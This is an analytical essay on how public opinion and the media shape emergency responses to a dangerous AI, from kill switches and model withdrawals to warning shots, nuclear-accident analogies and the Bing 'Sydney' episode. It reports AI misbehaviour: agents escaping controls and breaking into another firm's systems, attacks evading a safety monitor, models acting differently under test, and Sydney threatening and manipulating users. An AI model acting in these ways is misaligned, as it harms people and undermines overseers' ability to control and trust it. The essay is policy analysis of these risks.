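# Public Opinion, the Media and Emergency Responses to a Dangerous AI

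## What an AI emergency is and where the public comes in

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing, or seems about to cause, grave harm, and someone has hours to weeks to decide what to do. For example, officials might face a cyberattack spreading through water plants, power systems and self-driving cars. They suspect AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), but cannot rule out a foreign government or a terrorist group. Cutting off the data centres where the agents run might stop the attack if agents are behind it, but otherwise it would knock thousands of businesses offline for nothing, and the officials may not know who is responsible for another week. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which officials and analysts faced roughly this choice and thought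 it was worth isolating suspect data centres whoever the attacker was.

A real government would need the engineering and the legal power to do the same. It would also need the public to cooperate, or at least not to interfere, and its leaders would have to expect this before they acted. A measure is politically feasible if leaders can authorise it, carry it out and keep it in place, given how institutions and the public respond.

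### Loss of control and other emergencies

The emergency that worries researchers most is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which the system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that escapes from a test and that engineers stop the next morning could meet RAND's definition but would not meet the stricter one.

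This disagreement matters because laws now use the term. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no shared, usable understanding of it across a California statute, a bill in the US Senate, the European Union's code of practice and several companies' own policies. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection rests largely on tests that developers run themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Monitoring can also fail. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), half of 40 simulated attacks designed to test the automated monitor at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, escaped it in all ten trials. The officials in the opening case would therefore have incomplete evidence and no agreed threshold to judge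 it by. They would be arguing about whether this was an emergency while it was happening, probably in public.

An AI emergency could begin with a loss of control, with criminals or a hostile state misusing a system that works as its makers intended, or with an ordinary fault that spreads through services that depend on the system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that in cases of misuse and ordinary failure, there is an owner whom a government can order to act. If a system is outside control, there may be nobody to give that order to.

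Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies as they plan for natural disasters. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on American readiness, defines it as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats from AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

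### Emergency responses, from narrow to broad

An emergency response is a drastic measure taken at short notice. Colgan and colleagues arrange the options for stopping an AI system as a ladder, with cutting electricity as the last step because it is the least precise and the costliest. Halting AI training should be considered alongside the options on their ladder. It does nothing about a system that is already loose, but it can keep a more capable one from following. The speeds and costs below are rough estimates.

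| Response | Who can order it | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an agent or revoking its access | The developer, the cloud provider or the firm using it | Minutes | Whoever relied on that agent |
| Withdrawing a model | Its developer, by choice or under a government order | Hours | Every customer, and the developer |
| Shutting a data centre | Its operator; a court if the operator refuses | Hours with consent, longer through a court | Every business whose services run there |
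| Isolating a network | Internet carriers and exchanges, each for its own links | Uncertain, since the legal powers are untested or a poor fit | Everyone on that network |
| Cutting electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Slow under current US law | Possibly whole districts, hospitals included |
| Halting AI training | Each developer for its own work; many at once only through law or agreement | Quick for one firm, slow for an industry | Developers, their investors and future users |

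Companies already handle the narrowest emergencies as a matter of routine. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. OpenAI then rewrote its procedures. Axios reports that when an automated monitor raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This reverses the burden of proof in most institutions, where the person who wants to stop something has to prove the danger.

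Withdrawing a whole model is a much bigger step, and the United States government has already forced a company to do it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted them on 30 June, and general access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order was meant to guard against cyberattacks, but the think tank CEPA counts cyber defenders among the people it hurt.

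Officials have less power to take the broadest emergency measures. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and swiftly cut power to an AI system today. If the companies involved would not act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even a court order might not stop the system, since data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Broad measures could also do enormous harm. For the most extreme cases, Gruetzemacher contemplates shutting down critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

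People disagree about who should hold such powers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers asking for kill switches have left unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. According to the German broadcaster DW, one bill in Congress would have the affected company disable or throttle the technical processes behind a rogue agent. In November 2026 California's government proposed letting state officials halt a model at once, with judicial review to follow. The state does not have that power now and would need legislation to get it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal executive, by contrast, has shown that it can act first. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that no specific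 statute or set of rules limits when it may do so again.

### Three points at which the public matters

A company can pause one agent for half an hour without anyone else's approval. The broader the response, the more those running it depend on other people to authorise it, cooperate with it and sustain it.

Leaders have to decide whether to authorise an emergency response before they have heard from the public. They must guess how much credit they would get for preventing a disaster, and how much blame for lost business if the threat turned out not to be real (a false alarm). They may also have their own record to protect. In tabletop exercises that RAND ran in Europe, criminals were exploiting a model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* notes that acting against that company meant admitting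 a failure of governance. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can make leaders more likely to authorise a shutdown, because they know that food, medicine and backup power will hold out. This is plausible, but the argument is not based on a record of what leaders have done.

Whether an order has any effect depends on cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the order came, the company disputed it but obeyed the same day. That case was easy because it involved one firm and one letter. Isolating a network means reaching many private companies, and a single missed connection can defeat the effort. Ordinary users also affect whether an order works, because they can switch to another model. Halfway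 through the European exercises, a rival model appeared that was as capable as the first and free to download, and the state's leverage over the original developer was then of little use.

Governments and AI companies cannot count on much goodwill when they ask people to comply. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews British polling from 2023 in which 18% of adults were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, and 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

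Gruetzemacher separates containing a system from removing the threat it poses, and warns that lifting the containment too early would bring back the original danger. A shutdown might therefore have to last for weeks, while media attention fades and the costs grow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two US governors lost some of their emergency powers. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* uses both cases to argue for setting limits before an AI emergency. They also suggest that a long shutdown could lose its legal authority before the threat is removed.

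Automatic measures avoid some of this. Gruetzemacher compares them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange, because people set the rule in calm conditions and nobody has to argue for it during the emergency. They suit accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. Gruetzemacher expects a system that actively resists to require deliberate escalation, with someone in authority approving each step, and the public's reaction can again affect those decisions.

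### How opinion forms, and what it leaves out

One way news and other people shape that reaction is what researchers call framing, which means presenting the same subject so that some aspects or wordings stand out. This can change how people judge it. In the June withdrawal, for example, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the flaw in Fable 5 as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. People who read only one of these descriptions would have had good reason to think the government prudent or absurd, depending on which one they read.

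Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which problems people think are important. Weeks of headlines about the Hugging Face break-in could lead more people to see AI as an important national problem, even if no article argued that it was one. The strongest influence may come from a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. People who work on AI risk more often talk about a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people of a larger danger.

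Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, not which side they take. A voter can favour strict AI laws for years without considering them when deciding how to vote.

Social influence is change in a person's beliefs or behaviour caused by what others say, do or seem to believe. For example, an office worker reads a warning about a compromised AI assistant but keeps using it because everyone else still is. The same thing happens on a larger scale when people come to see a danger as greater or smaller as news of it passes through media, institutions and other people. This is called the social amplification of risk.

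An elite cue is a signal from a party leader, expert or other prominent figure that people use to form an opinion. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois has said that when experts and industry leaders warn about AI, "we should listen". President Trump has given the opposite cue, assuring people that there will always be something to stop a dangerous machine. Few voters can check either claim, so their opinions depend a good deal on whom they already trust.

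People don't always act on their opinions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, stress that people's thoughts about a subject differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into action. After the incidents of summer 2026, six in ten American adults rated the risk of AI someday destroying humanity as at least moderate, but most of them presumably continued their normal routines. To predict how people would behave in an emergency, one would want to know which side they take, how much they care, and what they would tolerate or give up, but surveys mostly measure which side they take.

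### What polls, experiments and history can show

A poll shows how a sample of people answered a particular question on a particular date. If pollsters repeat the question in the same words, it also shows change. Dreksler, Law and colleagues caution that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. They also found few high-quality studies that track opinion over time, and the great majority of questions in their database of AI surveys are about what people believe rather than what they feel or do. Polls about a shutdown have a further weakness because respondents must predict, under normal conditions, how they would react to something they have never lived through.

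Survey experiments are better at showing what causes opinions to change. Researchers randomly assign respondents to two groups, tell one that a shutdown would stop a dangerous AI and the other that it would take hospital systems offline, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. But respondents read one message alone, usually with no rival message, and typically answer within minutes. In an emergency they would hear dozens of messages, argue about them with their families and have days to change their minds.

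Unlike both of those, historical comparison shows what people actually did in pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, when the fear and losses were real and leaders' careers were at stake. But there are few cases, and nobody can rerun one with a different leader to compare the results. The comparison is also imperfect because, unlike a flood, an AI system may be invisible, may be useful to millions of people at the moment it becomes dangerous, and may resist the response.

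No AI system has yet done the kind of harm that would force a government to choose between a wide shutdown and a catastrophe, so researchers cannot observe such an emergency directly. The closest case is the June withdrawal. It involved an order, a company and some unhappy customers, but no visible victims, and the two sides never agreed on how serious the threat was. We can learn little from it about how people would behave if they were frightened and the network was down. The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has different faults, so it is most persuasive when several kinds support the same conclusion.

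That leaves room for three rival predictions. The first is that a visible AI disaster would lead people to demand action, quickly making drastic measures possible. The second is that people would dispute the warnings or forget them before leaders had done anything difficult. The third is that people would overreact, and their fear would push governments into measures more harmful than the danger.

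## The view that a visible AI disaster would make drastic action possible

Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity think a smaller disaster might prevent that, though they don't necessarily want one. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company saying in private that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate.

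On this view, drastic measures fail today because the danger is abstract. A politician who shut down a data centre now would take businesses offline to prevent something that has never happened, whereas after a disaster the aim would be to prevent a repeat. Some influential people have already said what would change their minds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much more significant action may eventually be warranted, but only on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A disaster would supply that evidence, and people like Amodei could then support strict measures without admitting that they had been wrong to wait.

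### From disaster to action

If an AI agent cut off electricity in several countries for a week, ministers and the public would all notice at once. That would make the blackout a focusing event in the sense used by Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who did most to develop the theory. Officials therefore couldn't settle on a quiet response before voters started asking questions. Speed also matters, because people might get used to AI-enabled fraud that did the same damage over five years.

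News coverage then surges. According to *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017), most people have no firm opinion on subjects they seldom think about, and a sudden wave of reporting can sway them. When coverage is heavy, viewers also know that everyone else has seen the same pictures, so a minister who already wanted to act can assume that colleagues and voters are thinking about the problem too.

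Next, people have to agree on what to blame. Investigators might trace the blackout to the agent's developer, to hackers who stole the agent, or to a utility that had ignored security updates for years, and each cause would call for a different remedy. People who hold this view expect the public to blame AI if the evidence is clear and those who predicted such an event are available to explain it.

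John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, first published in 1984, explains why a proposal must exist before the disaster. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe three streams that Kingdon thought normally run separately: problems competing for attention, solutions that experts have worked out, and politics, including the national mood. A policy window is a brief chance to join them. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs, and they may have spent years on a proposal while waiting for a problem to attach it to. Nobody can draft a good shutdown law in the week of a blackout, so legislators would need one that had already been written.

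Finally, opponents lose the power to block the proposal. In normal times an industry can delay a law by questioning the science and warning about job losses. The favourite example of an industry losing this power is the ozone layer, which AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes in its catalogue of events that activists used to change policy on risky technologies. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, could destroy ozone, and the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out. But by then DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had substitutes it could sell at a profit. The industry had lost much of its reason to resist, which may have mattered more than any loss of political power.

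Policy windows also close, and Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists Kingdon's reasons: the crisis passes, the problem seems to have been fixed, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Kingdon's theory explains well why some disasters change policy and others don't, but it is less useful for prediction. Critics quoted by DeLeo and colleagues complain that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on what the terms mean or how to measure them. If a researcher can decide afterwards whether a window was open, the theory will fit almost any outcome. Kingdon also set out to explain how problems reach the political agenda, and many problems reach it without producing a law, let alone a shutdown.

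### What an effective warning shot would need

Writers on AI governance have tried to predict which warning shots would lead to action. One set of five conditions is drawn from nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics.

- **Clear attribution.** Radioactive fallout in Sweden pointed to a Soviet reactor. By contrast, governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and the dispute has made it harder for them to cooperate.
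- **Harm across borders.** Governments have more reason to sign a treaty if the same event has hurt several of them.
- **Existing institutions.** Somebody has to call the meeting and draft the text. After Chernobyl the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had the Soviet Union as a member, did both.
- **Aligned interests.** The most powerful governments and companies must gain from acting, or at least not lose too much.
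- **A ready policy.** California's proposed power to halt a model is the kind of thing these writers have in mind.

The conditions about borders and institutions matter mainly for international agreements, because a government can shut a data centre on its own territory even if neither is met. For a national shutdown, the attribution and the ready policy would matter most.

Other writers add that the event must turn people against AI development. A disaster might instead increase support for it. If criminals used AI to design a virus, the public might demand more AI to develop vaccines. If they used it to attack water systems, companies could argue that only better AI can defend those systems. The event must also come early enough. A severe pandemic could leave governments with no time for anything else while AI companies carried on much as before.

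### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the best test of the view, because three serious accidents hit the same industry and pollsters asked about it before and after each one. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, compiled four decades of polls and measured how far the balance of opinion moved from one year to the next. The table gives their figure for the median country, alongside harms and policy results mostly from AI Impacts.

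| Accident | Harm | Shift against nuclear power | Policy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Too small to measure | About 11 points (11 countries) | Stricter safety rules; no new American plants begun for decades |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; an estimated 9,000 later cancer deaths, which is disputed | About 33 points (17 countries) | Closure of every nuclear plant in Italy; two international treaties |
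| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | An estimated 130 later cancer deaths; evacuation of more than 150,000 people | About 17 points (32 countries) | Closure of all Japan's reactors, some of which later reopened; German decision to close all reactors |

Three Mile Island supports the view somewhat less than it first appears to, because nuclear power was already in decline. The accident had no measurable effect on anyone's health, yet it seems to have stopped the industry's growth. But the sociologist Eugene Rosa points out in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that nobody had ordered an American reactor since 1978, the year before the accident, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. Bauer and colleagues also cite Rosa and Riley Dunlap's 1994 review of three decades of polling for the conclusion that the accident reinforced a decline in public support that had begun in the mid-1970s.

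Americans did not immediately turn against nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one in October 1978 and still outnumbered them after the accident. In a poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said that the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said that it had not affected their opinion. Opposition rose in Canada but if anything fell in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, although most French respondents considered the accident serious. The accident probably hastened a change that was already under way in the United States, but a visible AI disaster would need to have a larger effect than that to make drastic action possible.

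Chernobyl is much stronger evidence. It caused the largest shift in opinion, and governments agreed on two treaties within about five months, one requiring countries to report accidents and the other organising help. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the following year. But the change in opinion did not last everywhere. Across Europe, opposition jumped and then fell back towards its long-term trend, and support recovered through the 1990s and 2000s.

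Chernobyl's effect on American opinion is less clear. Rosa wrote that the accident turned the ambivalence left by Three Mile Island into firm opposition, which persisted in March 1999, when 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* attributes nearly the opposite finding to Rosa, that opposition grew in the early 1980s along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and that Chernobyl had little effect. The same expert's data can support both accounts, which is a reason to be wary of simple claims that an accident changed the public's mind. Whatever its cause, the opposition was not permanent. Bisconti Research (2026), a consultancy, found 77% of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 23% opposed, though it asked about nuclear energy in general, not about building plants.

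Estimates of how much Fukushima reduced support for nuclear power depend heavily on how researchers measured it. Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, used a 42-country poll that began within two weeks of the accident and asked people for both their current opinion and the one they had held before it. Using the same poll but leaving out Japan, Latré and colleagues found that support fell from 51% to 46.5%. They suspect that even this drop is too large, because the interviewers mentioned the accident before asking people to recall their earlier opinion. Bauer's larger figure comes from separate polls taken before and after the accident, in a different set of countries, and excludes undecided people.

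Much of the loss of support for nuclear power was also temporary. A later Ipsos MORI poll, reported by NS Energy, found that support had risen since April 2011 in 21 of 24 countries and fallen further in Japan, Poland and Spain. According to NucNet's *Public Opinion Influenced By Fukushima-Daiichi, Says Global Survey*, only a little over a quarter of people who opposed nuclear power said that the Fukushima accident had influenced them, although the share was 66% in South Korea.

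People who hold this view can accept all this. They need opinion to shift only long enough for a government to act, since the decision can outlast the public mood. A country that closes its reactors, or stops building them, can't easily reverse course when voters calm down. But a withdrawn AI model can return overnight, as Fable 5 did, so a shutdown made possible by public alarm could end almost as soon as the alarm did. To make it last, supporters would have to turn the shutdown into a law or a treaty before the public lost interest.

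### Why Germany closed its reactors and others did not

Germany's response to Fukushima is the closest thing in this history to an emergency shutdown. Within days Angela Merkel's government took the oldest reactors offline, and within months parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors, even though the accident was in Japan and no German reactor had failed. A disaster caused by AI at home might prompt a much stronger response.

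But people in Britain and the United States saw the same explosions on television, and their governments kept their reactors. GlobeScan polled 23 countries that summer for *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), and the firm's chairman remarked on how little the disaster had changed opinion in those two countries.

Kim and colleagues looked for the explanation in measurable features of each country. They concluded that support fell more in countries farther from Fukushima, and less in those that got more of their electricity from nuclear power. Neither result held up well when Latré and colleagues reanalysed the poll with methods better suited to people grouped within countries. They found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but this result disappeared when they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. The share of electricity from nuclear power made no significant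 difference.

A country's reaction to Chernobyl was a better guide to its reaction to Fukushima. Among the 11 countries for which Bauer and colleagues had data on both accidents, those that reacted more strongly to the first also tended to react more strongly to the second, with a correlation of 0.84. Eleven countries are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that people far from an accident interpret it through what they already believe. In Finland, for instance, public debate distinguished between Finnish and Japanese technology, and acceptance of nuclear power fell by only 7 points. An AI disaster would likewise reach people who had spent years hearing that AI was dangerous, useful or overvalued.

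Even a large change in opinion did not decide policy. Bauer and colleagues group Germany with Denmark, France and the United States as countries with a similar history of opinion. Acceptance of nuclear power in these countries fell by an average of about 22 points after Fukushima. Of the three that had reactors, Germany chose to close them all, France planned to close some and the United States carried on with nuclear power. Germany had a policy ready, since an earlier government had legislated a phase-out about a decade before and Merkel's had postponed it only in 2010. It also had an experienced anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that could win votes from the governing parties. Merkel was returning to a plan that many Germans already wanted, and Kingdon's theory would predict the quickest action under such conditions.

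It also helped that people could imagine doing without reactors. In the GlobeScan poll, 71% of respondents agreed that within 20 years their country could replace almost all its coal and nuclear power with energy efficiency and solar and wind power. AI has no such obvious substitute.

### From reactors to AI

A government that wants to close its nuclear reactors knows where they are, has licensed each one and can get electricity from somewhere else. AI is harder to switch off because it runs in hospitals, offices and phones, often without the user knowing, and anyone can copy a model that is free to download. People who expect drastic action after a disaster reply that nobody would need to switch off all AI. The most advanced systems come from a few companies and run in very large data centres, so a government could halt training or withdraw a particular model. This is a good answer for those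 two measures, and the order against Anthropic in June showed that a government can get a model withdrawn in a day. It is a much weaker answer for an emergency in which the dangerous system has already spread to computers that no company controls.

People who depend on a technology may also react to a disaster by defending it. Latré and colleagues cite a study which found that, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the regions that relied most on the oil industry became more favourable to drilling than other regions did. More than a billion people now use AI, and many would lose something in a shutdown. In polls taken after Fukushima, dependence on nuclear power did not protect support for it. But a household still gets the same electricity when a reactor closes, whereas people who use AI at work would notice its loss almost immediately.

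An AI system would leave no evidence as clear as radiation, and the companies involved would have every reason to blame something else. People who expect warnings to be disputed worry mainly that the public might not accept the evidence. But those who think a visible disaster would make drastic action possible can answer that the public has blamed technologies on much weaker grounds. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind the rise in European opposition to genetically modified food in the late 1990s, which ended in an effective moratorium across the European Union. If that account is right, AI could be stopped over a disaster it did not cause, which should worry anyone who wants the response to fit the danger.

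Timing is a more serious difficulty, because most of the nuclear results took far longer than an AI emergency would allow. The treaties took months even though the IAEA already existed, and Italy's referendum took more than a year. Only Germany's first closures came quickly enough to count as an emergency response. People who hold the view can reply that the disaster and the emergency need not be the same event, since a smaller disaster could produce the laws that officials would use in a later, larger one. The view then depends on the smaller disaster coming first and leaving enough time to legislate.

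Disasters look more powerful than they are because people remember the ones that were followed by policy change, such as Chernobyl and the ozone hole. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) emphasises that the effects of focusing events vary by time and subject. Ebola in 2014 produced calls for better preparation but no binding treaty. The suspicion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory led to no significant change in policy on virus research, and the evidence that extreme weather changes climate policy is unclear. People who hold the view reply that they claim only that a disaster will make drastic action possible if it is bad enough and the conditions are in place. This is reasonable, but it needs care, because whenever a disaster fails to do this, someone can find a condition that was missing.

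Fukushima comes closer to a fair test, since every country with reactors received the same news at the same time. About 30 countries operated reactors in 2017. Germany and Switzerland had decided to phase theirs out, France planned to reduce how many it had, and Japan had shut down all of its reactors before restarting some. Most of the other countries kept running theirs.

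## The view that warnings would be disputed or forgotten

On this view, people might not even agree that an AI accident had happened. Some would call it a software bug, others would blame hackers, and most would have lost interest before any minister had to do something unpopular. After Fukushima, governments disagreed about what to do, but everyone accepted that there had been a nuclear accident.

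### Why people would disagree about an incident

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If soldiers at a checkpoint fire over a car and it stops, they have fired a warning shot, but if they go on to kill the driver, people call it a shooting. By definition, then, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, and anyone who would prefer not to worry can point this out. Gwern thinks that a promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is circular, because people will call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them.

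The argument has three premises:

1. Every incident short of catastrophe has a harmless reading.
2. People with something to lose will promote that reading.
3. People with no prior picture of the danger will accept it.

Threats from an early AI system will usually be easy to interpret as harmless because the system will be too weak to carry them out. Gwern compares them to a small child coldly promising to kill you, which is funny because nearly all children grow into decent adults. Nobody can be as confident about what AI systems will become, but their threats are just as easy to laugh at. People also disagree about what near misses show. Cold War commanders sometimes came close to launching nuclear weapons, and some people conclude that the world was lucky, while others conclude that nuclear war was never likely.

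The company that built the system has an obvious reason to promote the harmless interpretation of an incident, and its engineers may sincerely believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book about the danger of superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect developers' incentives to keep experts from ever agreeing on what a single incident means. Most people can't check a company's account, and unless they already know why the incident might matter, they have little reason to try.

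Gwern's definition makes the argument look stronger than it is. Many people also use "warning shot" for events that do serious harm, and a week-long blackout in several countries could not be interpreted as harmless. But people could still blame the blackout on something other than AI, or see it as a reason to build better AI. To cover disasters, the argument needs the weaker premise that every incident short of catastrophe can be interpreted in a way that allows AI development to continue.

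Even people who privately accept a warning may not act on it. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. People leave when an alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. People who see only smoke still risk looking foolish, and in one experiment most groups of students stayed in a room as it filled with smoke. Yudkowsky expects many signs of danger from AI but none that makes it socially safe to react, as an alarm does, because somebody will always be able to dispute what each sign means.

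Yudkowsky was writing about signs that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly anything a person can, is close, but the reasoning also applies to accidents. After heavy news coverage of an incident, a minister would know that every colleague had heard about it, but not whether they had all drawn the same conclusion. The first to propose a shutdown could look hysterical.

Yudkowsky also proposes a "law of continued failure". For example, a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number will not become careful after criminals steal a hundred million of those numbers. This rule of thumb has exceptions. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA found the probable cause, redesigned the spacecraft and landed people on the Moon two years later. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this case and argue that NASA was already close to having a working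 rocket and understood every part of it, whereas AI companies can't trace their models' misbehaviour to a cause in the same way.

### The Bing chatbot called Sydney

The best-known disputed warning involved a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on OpenAI's technology, and in long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it.

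Some testers had strange conversations with Microsoft's new chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1* (2023) collects examples. In one, the chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its rules, that those rules mattered more than not harming him. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), it also compared Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

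Kevin Roose (2023) describes the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds hidden, dark desires. The chatbot listed hacking computers and spreading misinformation among such desires. When Roose pressed further, it added engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter then deleted the message. The chatbot later told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

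The *New York Times* put the conversation on its front page, as Fortune (2023) reported. Roose lost sleep over it, but he also told readers that the chatbot could only talk about such acts and that he had deliberately pushed it. Some people who worked on AI safety were more alarmed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, titled a post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), meaning that the chatbot's behaviour was plainly at odds with what its makers intended. In *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, another writer volunteered to panic while everyone else was calm, saying they had no status to lose. Yudkowsky had described this embarrassment about showing alarm.

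Microsoft treated the problem as a fault in a product that most people liked. The company said in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that most users would never run into this, and that 71% had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that about a million testers had produced only a handful of bad examples. But Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, admitted to Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had professed love or described dark desires.

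Not much changed. Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 conversations a day, then soon raised the limits to six and 60, according to *Bing Unbound*. The chatbot also began to decline questions about how it worked. On 22 February, less than a week after the main fixes, Microsoft announced that it was putting the chatbot on smartphones and would add it to Skype. O'Brien (2023), whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler, reported this in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*.

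Sydney then became a joke. Gwern recalls people setting its outbursts to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". By then people were reporting similar personalities in other companies' models, possibly because those models had been trained on transcripts of Sydney. Microsoft had made the behaviour rarer in one product without finding out what caused it.

All this fits Gwern's argument well, but people who saw Sydney as harmless were mostly right. The chatbot couldn't make a virus or hack a computer, so the mild reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to a system that could.

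The episode also casts doubt on the premise about people with no prior picture of the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who had already written at length about the risk of an AI catastrophe, asked whether Sydney was an early sign of it and answered "yes and no". He guessed, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen and had not developed goals of its own. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, came to a similar judgement in *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*. Meanwhile, *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that two well-known sceptics, the scientist Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts, had become more worried. Marcus was especially concerned about how hastily companies were releasing such products. Knowing about the danger can help people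 recognise both incidents that matter and incidents that probably don't.

### Four ways a warning can fail

A warning can fail because people do not notice it, blame the wrong thing, have grown used to similar incidents, or draw the wrong lesson. These failures need different remedies.

Sydney had disturbed users months before Microsoft's launch, according to Fortune, but it became a major story only when journalists tried it. An incident inside a company might get even less attention, since engineers could fix the problem and tell nobody. A law requiring companies to report incidents would help with this problem but would do little about the other failures.

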